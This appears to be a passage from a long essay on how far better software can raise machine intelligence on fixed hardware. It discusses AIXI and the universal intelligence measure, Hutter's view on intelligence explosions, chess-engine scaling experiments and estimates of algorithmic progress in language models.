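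The failures of early AI are weaker evidence than they once were. In 2007 Hall described automatic programming as one of the least developed parts of the field, and predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models have since become capable programmers, so the idea of an AI system working on its own code is no longer far-fetched. This doesn't show how far such a system could get before it too stopped finding improvements.

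Hall finds some evidence for universality in evolution. If evolution were like AM, it should have stalled at single-celled organisms, but it went on to produce brains. He also points to Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than those of modern humans but whose technology, he says, hardly changed for 100,000 years. He infers that modern humans had a general ability to learn that Neanderthals lacked. If so, better software mattered more than larger hardware. But Neanderthals could also have invented so little because their population was small and scattered.

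Hall finds the history of science most convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory and a short life, and may never give up a mistaken idea, but the scientific community can replace its members and try many approaches. For example, Alfred Wegener argued for continental drift when most geologists rejected it, and the field eventually accepted it. Hall reasons that if people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them that works the way science does, so human-level intelligence would be enough for unlimited learning.

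But science has never run on fixed hardware, so its history does not show what a community with a fixed number of members and fixed memory would achieve. A single computer simulating a thousand scientists would also have to divide its operations among them, so each would think at a thousandth of the speed of one simulated alone.

Hall suspects that the average person may be just below universality. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself at an accelerating rate. He chose 140 because he believes research scientists need about that much, and because roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. But these figures describe who gets such jobs and don't show that someone with a lower IQ and a thousand years to work would get stuck.

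## AIXI: the best possible agent with unlimited computing

Counting programs shows that a fixed computer has a best program by any given measure of intelligence, but we still need to choose the measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one. They condensed many psychologists' definitions of intelligence into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed this as a formula. An imaginary agent called AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000, gets the highest possible score.

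### A score for any agent

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

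The agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
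- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen universal computer, known as the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, between 0 and 1.

Each additional bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 30-bit program gives about one in a billion. Some such weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally.

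Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and then 58. An intelligence test marks 58 as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving the simple ones more weight.

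The measure rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical test that comes close to it.

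The score ignores how long an agent takes to think, because the environment waits for each action. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. By this measure, a program that takes the same actions as an older one in a thousandth of the time is no more intelligent. But most real tasks have deadlines, and in those tasks the faster program could use the time it saves to choose better actions.

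### How AIXI chooses, and what it costs

AIXI starts with every program that could be producing its environment. It discards those that do not match what it has seen, and gives the shorter of the remaining programs more weight. Then it works through every possible sequence of future actions and responses, finds the plan with the highest expected reward, and takes the first action in that plan. It repeats this after each new observation.

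Suppose two programs remain. Pulling the left-hand lever always earns half a point in both. Pulling the right-hand lever earns nothing in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and a full point in the second, which is 12 bits long. The first program is two bits shorter, so AIXI considers it four times as likely and gives the two programs probabilities of 80% and 20%.

With one turn left, AIXI pulls the left-hand lever, because half a point is better than a 20% chance of one point. With ten turns left, it tries the right-hand lever. If that gives a point, AIXI keeps pulling it and earns 10 points in all. If not, it goes back to the left-hand lever and earns 4.5. The average is 5.6 points, compared with 5 for pulling the left-hand lever every time. Without any separate instruction to explore, AIXI experiments whenever it expects the information to gain it more points than the experiment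 loses. Here, that happens when more than four turns remain.

No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that fits the evidence, it would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time before producing anything and others run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which are which. Even if AIXI could find the program, planning would take too much computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures.

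Other agents can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a program could store a table of what AIXI would do in every situation up to a certain turn. If rewards after that turn count for little, the program will score almost as well as AIXI. But like the clerk's file of ready-made replies, the table would be impossibly large, and someone would have to know what AIXI would do in order to fill it in.

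*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. On each turn, it runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Among the programs proven never to overestimate this reward, AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate.

Each turn takes about t × 2^l steps, the same kind of running time as Levin's search through every program. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* also counts the steps needed to find the proofs before the first turn, which is about p² × 2^p for proofs of up to p bits.

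AIXI's instructions fit on a page. With unlimited computing power, the most intelligent agent by this measure needs hardly any clever software because it can try everything. As with Levin's search, computing power can replace insight in principle, but not on any real machine. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess easy, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has defined those problems precisely enough for a machine to search for the answer.

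### Whether intelligence can explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses this theory to ask what an intelligence explosion would consist of. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world and asks what would change if someone gave it more computing power.

If the extra power speeds up the inhabitants and their world equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems slower. If it speeds up only the inhabitants, they have more time to think about each observation. If it speeds up only their surroundings, they get more information before each decision but less time to consider it. Hutter expects both kinds of change to improve decisions up to a point. A weather forecaster who receives new readings every hour and thinks a thousand times faster has nearly six weeks to study each set. The extra time will probably improve her forecasts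 at first, but eventually she will have learned all she can from the readings and will spend most of the six weeks waiting for more.

Extra time also helps only if a program can use it. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, but on realistic learning problems they usually level off below the best possible answer. A better program might get past that level when more speed would not.

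Hutter then turns to worlds in which intelligence clearly has a maximum. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, making a perfect player faster doesn't improve its play. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. No existing computer can do that, so chess players can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not enough to build a perfect player of Go, a board game with far more possible positions.

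Even if intelligence has a maximum, a change of scale can make its measured growth infinite. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence of 1, and programs improve steadily until they reach it. If we convert each program's intelligence, I, to a score of 1 / (1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The score goes to infinity when the programs become perfect, though the new scale doesn't change how they play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5.

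The new scale can measure something real, however. If I is the chance of getting one step of a task right, 1 / (1 − I) is the average number of steps up to and including the first mistake. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing a thousand steps without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 37%. This improvement is barely noticeable on single steps, but it makes a large difference in long tasks that require every step to be right.

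Hutter gives another reason a small gain near the top could matter. In a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, one with a tiny advantage might win every important contest, as a runner can win a race by a hundredth of a second. He admits the analogy is weak, but repeated competition is a better example. Suppose two rivals start with 100 coins each and bet one coin at a time until one of them has everything. If one has a 51% chance of winning each bet, she ends up with all the coins about 98% of the time.

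So a limit on intelligence does not limit its consequences in the same way. Still, Hutter thinks an explosion is implausible if the society's computing power stays fixed, "even with algorithmic improvements". He expects its members to keep producing inventions, fashions and art, and perhaps to go through sudden upheavals, but he regards most of this as change like that in human societies. They could easily copy objects but not build themselves faster computers. If the society got more computing power and used it only to add members, he argues, each individual's intelligence would still have a limit. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he doubts that this continues at every size.

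This is more a judgement than a conclusion from the theory. Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise far beyond the human level, not a rise to infinity, so an upper limit on intelligence would rule out an explosion only if people were already near that limit. He says there are no good arguments that they are, and that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he cannot exclude the possibility that people are already close to the best that any agent could do with the same senses. Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity*, a blog post about the essay, describes him as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to faster. Someone who expects large gains from software can therefore accept everything Hutter proves and still reject his view of fixed computing power.

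### How much depends on the reference machine

The formula measures each environment by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. Someone could design a universal computer on which a bizarre environment has a very short program. Legg and Hutter knew this, but expected that switching between simple universal computers would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

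Leike and Hutter later showed how large the difference can be. In the two-lever example, if the reference machine makes the first program 3 bits long while the second is still 12, AIXI assigns the first program 512 times the probability of the second. It will then not try the right-hand lever unless more than 512 turns remain. If fewer remain, it will never discover that it was wrong.

Their more extreme case is what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is what an agent believes before it has seen any evidence. They choose a reference machine that makes one environment seem very likely. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a certain rule, but if the agent breaks the rule once, it never gets any reward again. AIXI then obeys the rule as long as doing so brings some small reward, so it never finds out whether the threat is real. The rule could be to get only every third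 prediction right in a game of predicting zeros and ones. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, less often than someone who guessed by tossing a coin.

The bias needed for this is surprisingly small. To make the agent obey whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, the biased machine needs a prefix of only 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter also prove that, on a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing has almost the highest possible score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a choice of machine that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

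One reply is that such machines are unnatural and a sensible choice would avoid them. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but an earlier attempt to find a uniquely natural machine failed. Another reply is to make AIXI experiment more than it calculates is worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the starting beliefs matter less in the long run, but an agent that tries everything will eventually take a fatal action.

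For any particular reference machine, the scores still have an upper limit, but nobody can give a neutral figure for how far present software, or a person, falls short of it. Real minds have the same difficulty to some extent. Evolution gave people expectations that suit life on Earth, and a mind with other expectations might learn faster somewhere else but very slowly here.

### Software without hardware

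Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the trouble with AIXI stems from the deeper mistake of calling a program intelligent by itself. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, and Bennett says software is only a particular arrangement of hardware. He compares the mistake to Descartes's view that the mind was a separate substance that acted on the body through a gland in the brain.

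Bennett proposes describing an agent as part of its environment, using a finite list of facts that its hardware can represent. He argues that such an agent learns best by choosing the least specific rule that fits its examples, not the shortest. Its hardware limits which rules it can express, and therefore how well it can do. Bennett calls this limit objective, and takes it to suggest that future AI will be safer but more limited than many people expect. But his argument assumes that all tasks are equally likely, on the grounds that nothing in the environment favors some goals over others, much as Legg and Hutter assume Occam's razor.

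Bennett's criticism matters most when someone ranks programs without saying what they will run on. It matters much less on a fixed computer, where the interpreter stays the same and any difference in what two programs achieve must come from the programs. Under his theory, too, fixed hardware sets a limit. His criticism does cast doubt on claims that a program would be equally intelligent on any machine, since a different machine may have different senses, memory and deadlines.

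### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to any single score for intelligence. In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that definitions of general intelligence are either circular or close to magic, and that no logician has set out what an ideal general intelligence would consist of.

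AIXI attempts to do that. It can get things wrong and has to learn from experience, so it is neither circular nor magical. Pinker could fairly answer that we can't learn much from AIXI about the systems people might build, because it is an ideal nobody can run and it depends on an arbitrary choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter give Kelly's argument some mathematical support. They prove that, across all environments a computer could simulate, an agent that does better than another in some must do worse in others. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly the choices it makes and punishes any others. So any ranking of agents depends on how much weight each environment gets.

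But nobody cares about the invented environments, and one agent can be better than another at every task people do care about. An adult can do practically everything a two-year-old can, and much more. Kelly's argument also doesn't settle how much better software could get on fixed hardware. If intelligence consists of many skills, the limit for that hardware is a frontier instead of a single highest point. At the frontier, a program can get better at one skill only by getting worse at another, perhaps because both need the same memory. Present software could be far below this frontier in every skill, and then a new program could improve all of them at once.

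### Conclusions need observations

No amount of thinking makes up for missing evidence. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note if she says yes and loses it if she says no. After a dozen notes, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But if she says yes to the thirteenth, the man shoots her. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent player did nothing wrong, because she had no evidence that the thirteenth note would be different.

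Evidence also limits how precise a conclusion can be. After 100 tosses of a biased coin, the best estimate of how often it lands heads is typically off by up to about 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 tosses, even with AIXI's unlimited computing.

Some things are hard to predict even from excellent evidence. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the weather a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 40 days. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has such limits, but concludes that AI could still do substantially better than people by simulating what might happen and recognising patterns more reliably.

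That seems right, because people often fail to use the evidence they have, as astronomers did with Mercury's orbit before Einstein. Better software can also choose more informative experiments or learn the same thing from fewer examples, and Legg and Hutter's score rewards an agent for learning quickly. So how much a lack of evidence limits a mind on fixed hardware depends on the subject. It can work everything out from the axioms in mathematics, but in medicine it may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life.

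### The energy cost of computing

Computing power is finite too, and part of the reason is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, or 293 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum.

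Landauer's limit would allow the brain between 700 and 7 million erasures per operation, based on the usual estimates of its computing power. Nobody knows how many erasures it needs, so brains may already be fairly efficient, or it may be that a machine using the same energy could do thousands of times as much.

Today's computers are far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or about 3 × 10¹³ for each 20 watts. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the limit would allow about 250,000 times as many operations on the same power. Engineers might get round the limit, because it applies only to erasing information, and a computer that could run each step backwards would not need to erase much. They could also run computers at lower temperatures, which reduces the minimum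 energy needed to erase a bit, though cooling takes energy too. Hutter mentions physical limits of this sort and concludes that today's computers are very far from them.

Even enormous computing power would do little to help a method like AIXItl's. A room-temperature computer that used the Sun's entire output for as long as the universe has existed could erase about 6 × 10⁶⁴ bits. If testing a program took only one erasure, the computer could test every program of up to about 214 bits, or 27 typed characters. None of this changes what a better program could do on an existing computer.

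## Chess programs on old and new computers

Chess allows a direct test of what better software can do on an existing computer. An experimenter can slow a new program to the speed of an old machine, or run an old program on a new machine, and count the wins. Few other fields have decades-old programs that still run, or such an exact measure of skill.

### Ratings and the historical record

Chess ratings, also known as Elo ratings after the physicist Arpad Elo, use Rasch's formula in different units, with a draw as half a win:

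expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, or 64 game points from 100 games. A lead of 200 rating points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them. An average club player is rated about 1,500, and Kasparov was rated about 2,850 in 1997.

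Chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, according to Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). To estimate how much of this came from hardware, she looked at how ratings rise with computing power. In the 1970s the programmer of Belle, an early chess machine, had played it against copies of itself that looked one move further ahead, which takes about six times the computing. Each extra move added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. Enthusiasts later estimated that each doubling of processor speed added 60 points. If speeds doubled every two years, that would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace concluded that hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress, but called the estimates "very noisy".

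Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributed far more of the improvement to hardware. They compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the differences in rating. But programmers were also improving their methods over the same years, so the 242 points probably include much of the gain from better software.

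### A new program at an old speed

In the online post *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a free chess program released by volunteers in 2016. He limited how many positions it could examine and had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older programs. At the speed of an Intel 486, a home computer chip from 1994, its rating still matched Kasparov's. IBM's Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 specially built chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

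In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the comparison with better figures for the speed of old machines and moved the date to 1997. Programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so he put the advantage of better software at ten years of hardware progress at most. He warned that his speeds for old machines could be wrong by a factor of a few. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, he mentioned giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. The extra memory may not matter much, since in the Stockfish project's own tests, published as *Useful data*, version 15.1 lost only about 50 points when its store of recent results shrank from 64 megabytes to one.

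Hippke's second test gives the rating of Stockfish 8 at different speeds:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating while examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined 100,000 in half a millisecond. The comparison is rough, because Kasparov earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against programs. But even if Stockfish needed ten times as many positions to match him, it would still need far fewer than Deep Blue did.

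Hippke suspected that better software could not make up for a very slow machine indefinitely, writing that "improvements will never go to infinity". He guessed that the total gain at the speed of a 486 would stay below a thousandfold. He had no proof, and nobody had designed Stockfish to play well when examining only 4,300 positions. Kasparov looked at perhaps a few positions a second, so strong chess doesn't require examining many. It may still require a lot of computing for each one, since a brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations a second by the usual estimates.

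### An old program at a new speed

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Good home processors had become only eight times faster in those years, which was enough to close between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on how he measured it. Slowing the newer version about thirtyfold also made the two equal, so eight years of better software improved play about as much as a computer 30 times faster would have.

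The result was very different for Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern hardware, drawing 18 and winning none, which put it about 940 points behind. Its rating rose only about 275 points, from 2,415 on a 1994 computer to about 2,690 on hardware with roughly 200 times the computing power. By this calculation, hardware accounts for 23% of the progress over 25 years, and software for 77%.

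In Hippke's somewhat uneven data, Stockfish 8 made almost the same gain, from 2,439 to 2,716, with a single doubling of computing. Rebel gained little from its extra speed even though far better play was possible, so its own methods limited its play.

Rebel's results also show why converting better software into an equivalent amount of computing can be misleading. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 and Rebel were equal when Stockfish examined 800 times fewer positions. But Rebel gained about 36 points per doubling of computing, so closing the 940-point gap with Stockfish at full speed would take 26 more doublings, or about 80 million times the computing. A move that took one second would take more than two years. The programs' ratings come from different lists, and Rebel's old rating could easily be 200 points too high. In that case, Rebel gained more per doubling than it seems, and the figure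 falls to about 40,000. That is still far more than 800, even assuming that Rebel's gains would not shrink further.

Part of Rebel's weakness may come from running on a machine its programmer never planned for. Paul Christiano, who proposed the experiment, raised this possibility in the title of his 2021 post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* A 1990s programmer with a 2021 computer might have written a much better program than Rebel without any of the ideas that came later.

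### Where the improvement came from

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) leads to 729 million positions. The program doesn't need to examine most of them. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level, and is now considering another. If one of Black's replies wins White's queen, the program can reject the move without examining Black's other 29 replies. If it always tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions to choose the same move.

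Modern programs also skip moves that merely look bad. This sometimes causes a mistake, but it lets them look much further ahead. In the project's tests, Stockfish 10 had to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to look 49 moves ahead from the start of a game. That difference comes from needing only about 13% more positions for each extra move, compounded over 49 moves. Stockfish 17 examines those 49 moves less thoroughly, so the real reduction is not quite as large as the figure suggests.

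Better evaluation has also made chess programs stronger. Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions by rules that experts wrote by hand and adjusted through testing. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the small neural network that replaced these rules. Developers trained the network on millions of positions that a program had already searched, so that it could estimate the result of a search without doing one. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second but still made the program at least 80 points stronger.

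The developers made a similar trade in late 2025, with a network that takes account of which pieces are under threat. In the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming*, a tester reported that the network slowed the program severely but helped more as thinking time increased. So software that helps on a fast computer may be useless on a slow one.

### Computing stored in the program

A trained network contains the results of earlier computing. For Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the developers trained networks on over 100 billion positions that another program, Leela Chess Zero, had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, later in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions. Leela itself learned chess mainly by playing against itself, which also took a great deal of computing. A home computer from 1997 would have needed about 3,200 years to spend only one second on each of 100 billion positions.

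The finished network comes inside the program file, and Stockfish can run it on an ordinary processor. So the owner of a modest computer can use the network but could not have made it on that computer. For her, all of the improvement comes from software. A program that had to improve itself on that computer alone would miss most of that improvement.

Hippke's result for 1997 does not depend on this kind of training, because Stockfish 8 had no neural network. But its developers needed many computers to test their ideas. Most changes to Stockfish add a rating point or two at best. If three games in five are draws, it takes about 50,000 games to tell a gain of two points from luck. One computer playing a game an hour would need almost six years to check a single change. The Stockfish project does this in hours or days because volunteers lend it their machines.

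### What a doubling of thinking time adds

In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller had Komodo 9.3, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, play against a copy of itself with half as much thinking time. He ran 3,000 games at each of eight time limits. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reports that doubling the time from 10 to 20 seconds per game gained 144 rating points, while doubling it from 21 to 43 minutes gained only 51.

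Over the same range, draws rose from 49% of games to 77%. A draw pulls the score towards 50%, so a high draw rate makes the stronger player's lead look small. The forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* argues that this causes much of the apparent decline, and Strangmüller's figures support that. In the fastest match, the copy with more time won 7.7 games for each one it lost. In the slowest, it won 4.3. If we ignore draws, doubling the time was worth about 355 points in the fastest match and 254 in the slowest, a fall of 28%, compared with 65% when draws count.

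### How close programs are to perfect play

Most experts think that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect player can win only when its opponent makes a mistake, so its rating depends on how often that happens. If today's best program lost 5% of its games against a perfect player and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 52.5% and be rated only about 17 points higher. If the program lost half its games and still drew the rest, the gap would be about 190 points.

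Estimates of the highest possible chess rating are little more than guesses. Grace wrote in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that she knew of no particular upper bound. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos guessed that extra thinking time would stop improving Komodo's results against itself at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800. According to a post in *Real engine ELO*, by January 2026 Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 in fast games but only 3,600 in slower ones. The two figures come from separate rating lists, so neither shows that programs have reached the limit.

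Endgames provide better evidence, because tables give the result of perfect play in every position with only a few pieces left. In ten-second games, access to the tables for six pieces or fewer gained Stockfish 10 about 16 points, but Stockfish 15 less than 3. Stockfish 15 could evidently play those endings almost perfectly without the tables. This doesn't show how well it plays with all 32 pieces on the board.

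Stockfish is still improving, though its gains are smaller in slow games. Between January 2020 and January 2026, its rating in the Computer Chess Index (2026) rose 395 points at the fastest of three speeds and 225 at the slowest. Its developers reported that version 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and that version 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

The gains are smaller in slow games partly because two strong programs usually draw when they start from an ordinary opening. In the project's tests from such openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 108 points in fast games and by 72 in games six times as long. Its lead was about 165 points at both speeds when the games began from openings that favoured one side, which produce fewer draws. Measured in computing, its advantage was larger in the slow games, where Stockfish 14 needed 16 times as much thinking time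 to match it, compared with about 6 times as much in the fast games.

The stronger program's lead in points can shrink even while better software still helps, because the game may give the better player too few chances to win. This happens in noughts and crosses, one of Hutter's examples of a world where intelligence has a maximum. A reader of Hippke's post on old engines suggested measuring how large a disadvantage in pieces a stronger program could overcome. That measure would still separate strong programs even if every game with equal pieces ended in a draw. It would also have a limit, because no program can win from a lost position unless its opponent makes a mistake.

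## Language models: what better software has added

A language model learns to predict text. During training, a computer feeds it trillions of words in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The parameters are part of the model's software.

Researchers can compare old and new chess programs by having them play each other on the same computer. But developers seldom retrain an old language model on a new computer, so most estimates of software progress in language models compare published models that differ in size, training text and method all at once.

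### The computing needed to reach a fixed score

Researchers usually measure software progress by choosing a test score and finding how much computing developers needed each year to train a model that reached it. Suppose the first such model took 27 × 10²¹ FLOP, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. Developers could match the score with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP after one year, 3 × 10²¹ after two and 10²¹ after three, a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the gain is the same at every scale, a developer who still uses the original amount of computing gets a model as good as the old methods would have produced with 27 times as much.

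The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's average error in predicting the next token:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that remains however large N and D get, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and his colleagues assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text, so a model from a later year performs as if N and D were larger than they are. On this assumption, they estimated that the computing needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

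A single test is little use for tracking progress over many years, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 38 tests and 179 models on one scale. Its formula is Rasch's plus a number for each test that sets how sharply scores rise with ability. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) has 2.65.

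The study used three families of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of software from that of computing power. Models in a family share a method and differ mainly in size. Training with ten times as much computing power raised a model's capability score by about 0.39. Among the best models of each period, the part of the score that computing power did not explain rose by about 0.3 a year. A year of better software was therefore worth about as much as a sixfold increase in computing power.

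MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training. It estimates that the training needed to reach a given level fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. This includes gains from post-training, the further training and other techniques that developers apply once a model has learned to predict text.

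Running a trained model has also become cheaper. *The price of progress*, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with freely available models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that the price fell by a factor of 3.2 each year.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Fall in one year | Fall over three years |
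|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training a model to predict text | 2.7-fold | 20-fold |
| *The price of progress*, 2025 | Running a model that answers science questions | 3.2-fold | 33-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training a model to reach a combined score on 38 tests | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| MIRI, 2025 | Training the most efficient model at each level, with post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 4,100- to 216,000-fold |

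### Why the estimates disagree

*The price of progress* measured the cost of running models, while the 2024 study measured training, so their results could have differed widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, compares both results with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a fourfold improvement a year. All three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. The agreement is reassuring, but each figure has wide error margins, and training and running costs need not fall at the same rate.

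Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much extra computing helps. In the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates from two of the three Llama families suggest that better software cut the computing needed for a given score four- or fivefold a year, but the estimate from the third is twentyfold. Extra computing raised scores less in that family, so more of the overall rise is attributed to software. Ho and colleagues give a full range from no gain to fiftyfold.

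Newer models also tend to be built with both better methods and more computing power, so it is hard to tell which improved them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models, and several of its staff worked on the estimates above.

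The measured gain from software also depends on the target score. One early study found that the computing needed to match the image program AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that an easier target would have made software look less important, because old methods could have reached it with a little more computing. If the target were hard enough, old methods might never reach it, and all the progress would be attributed to software. For example, even a vast amount of computing barely brought the old chess program Rebel closer to Stockfish. In such cases the efficiency gain is enormous or infinite, and mostly shows that the new program can do something the old one couldn't.

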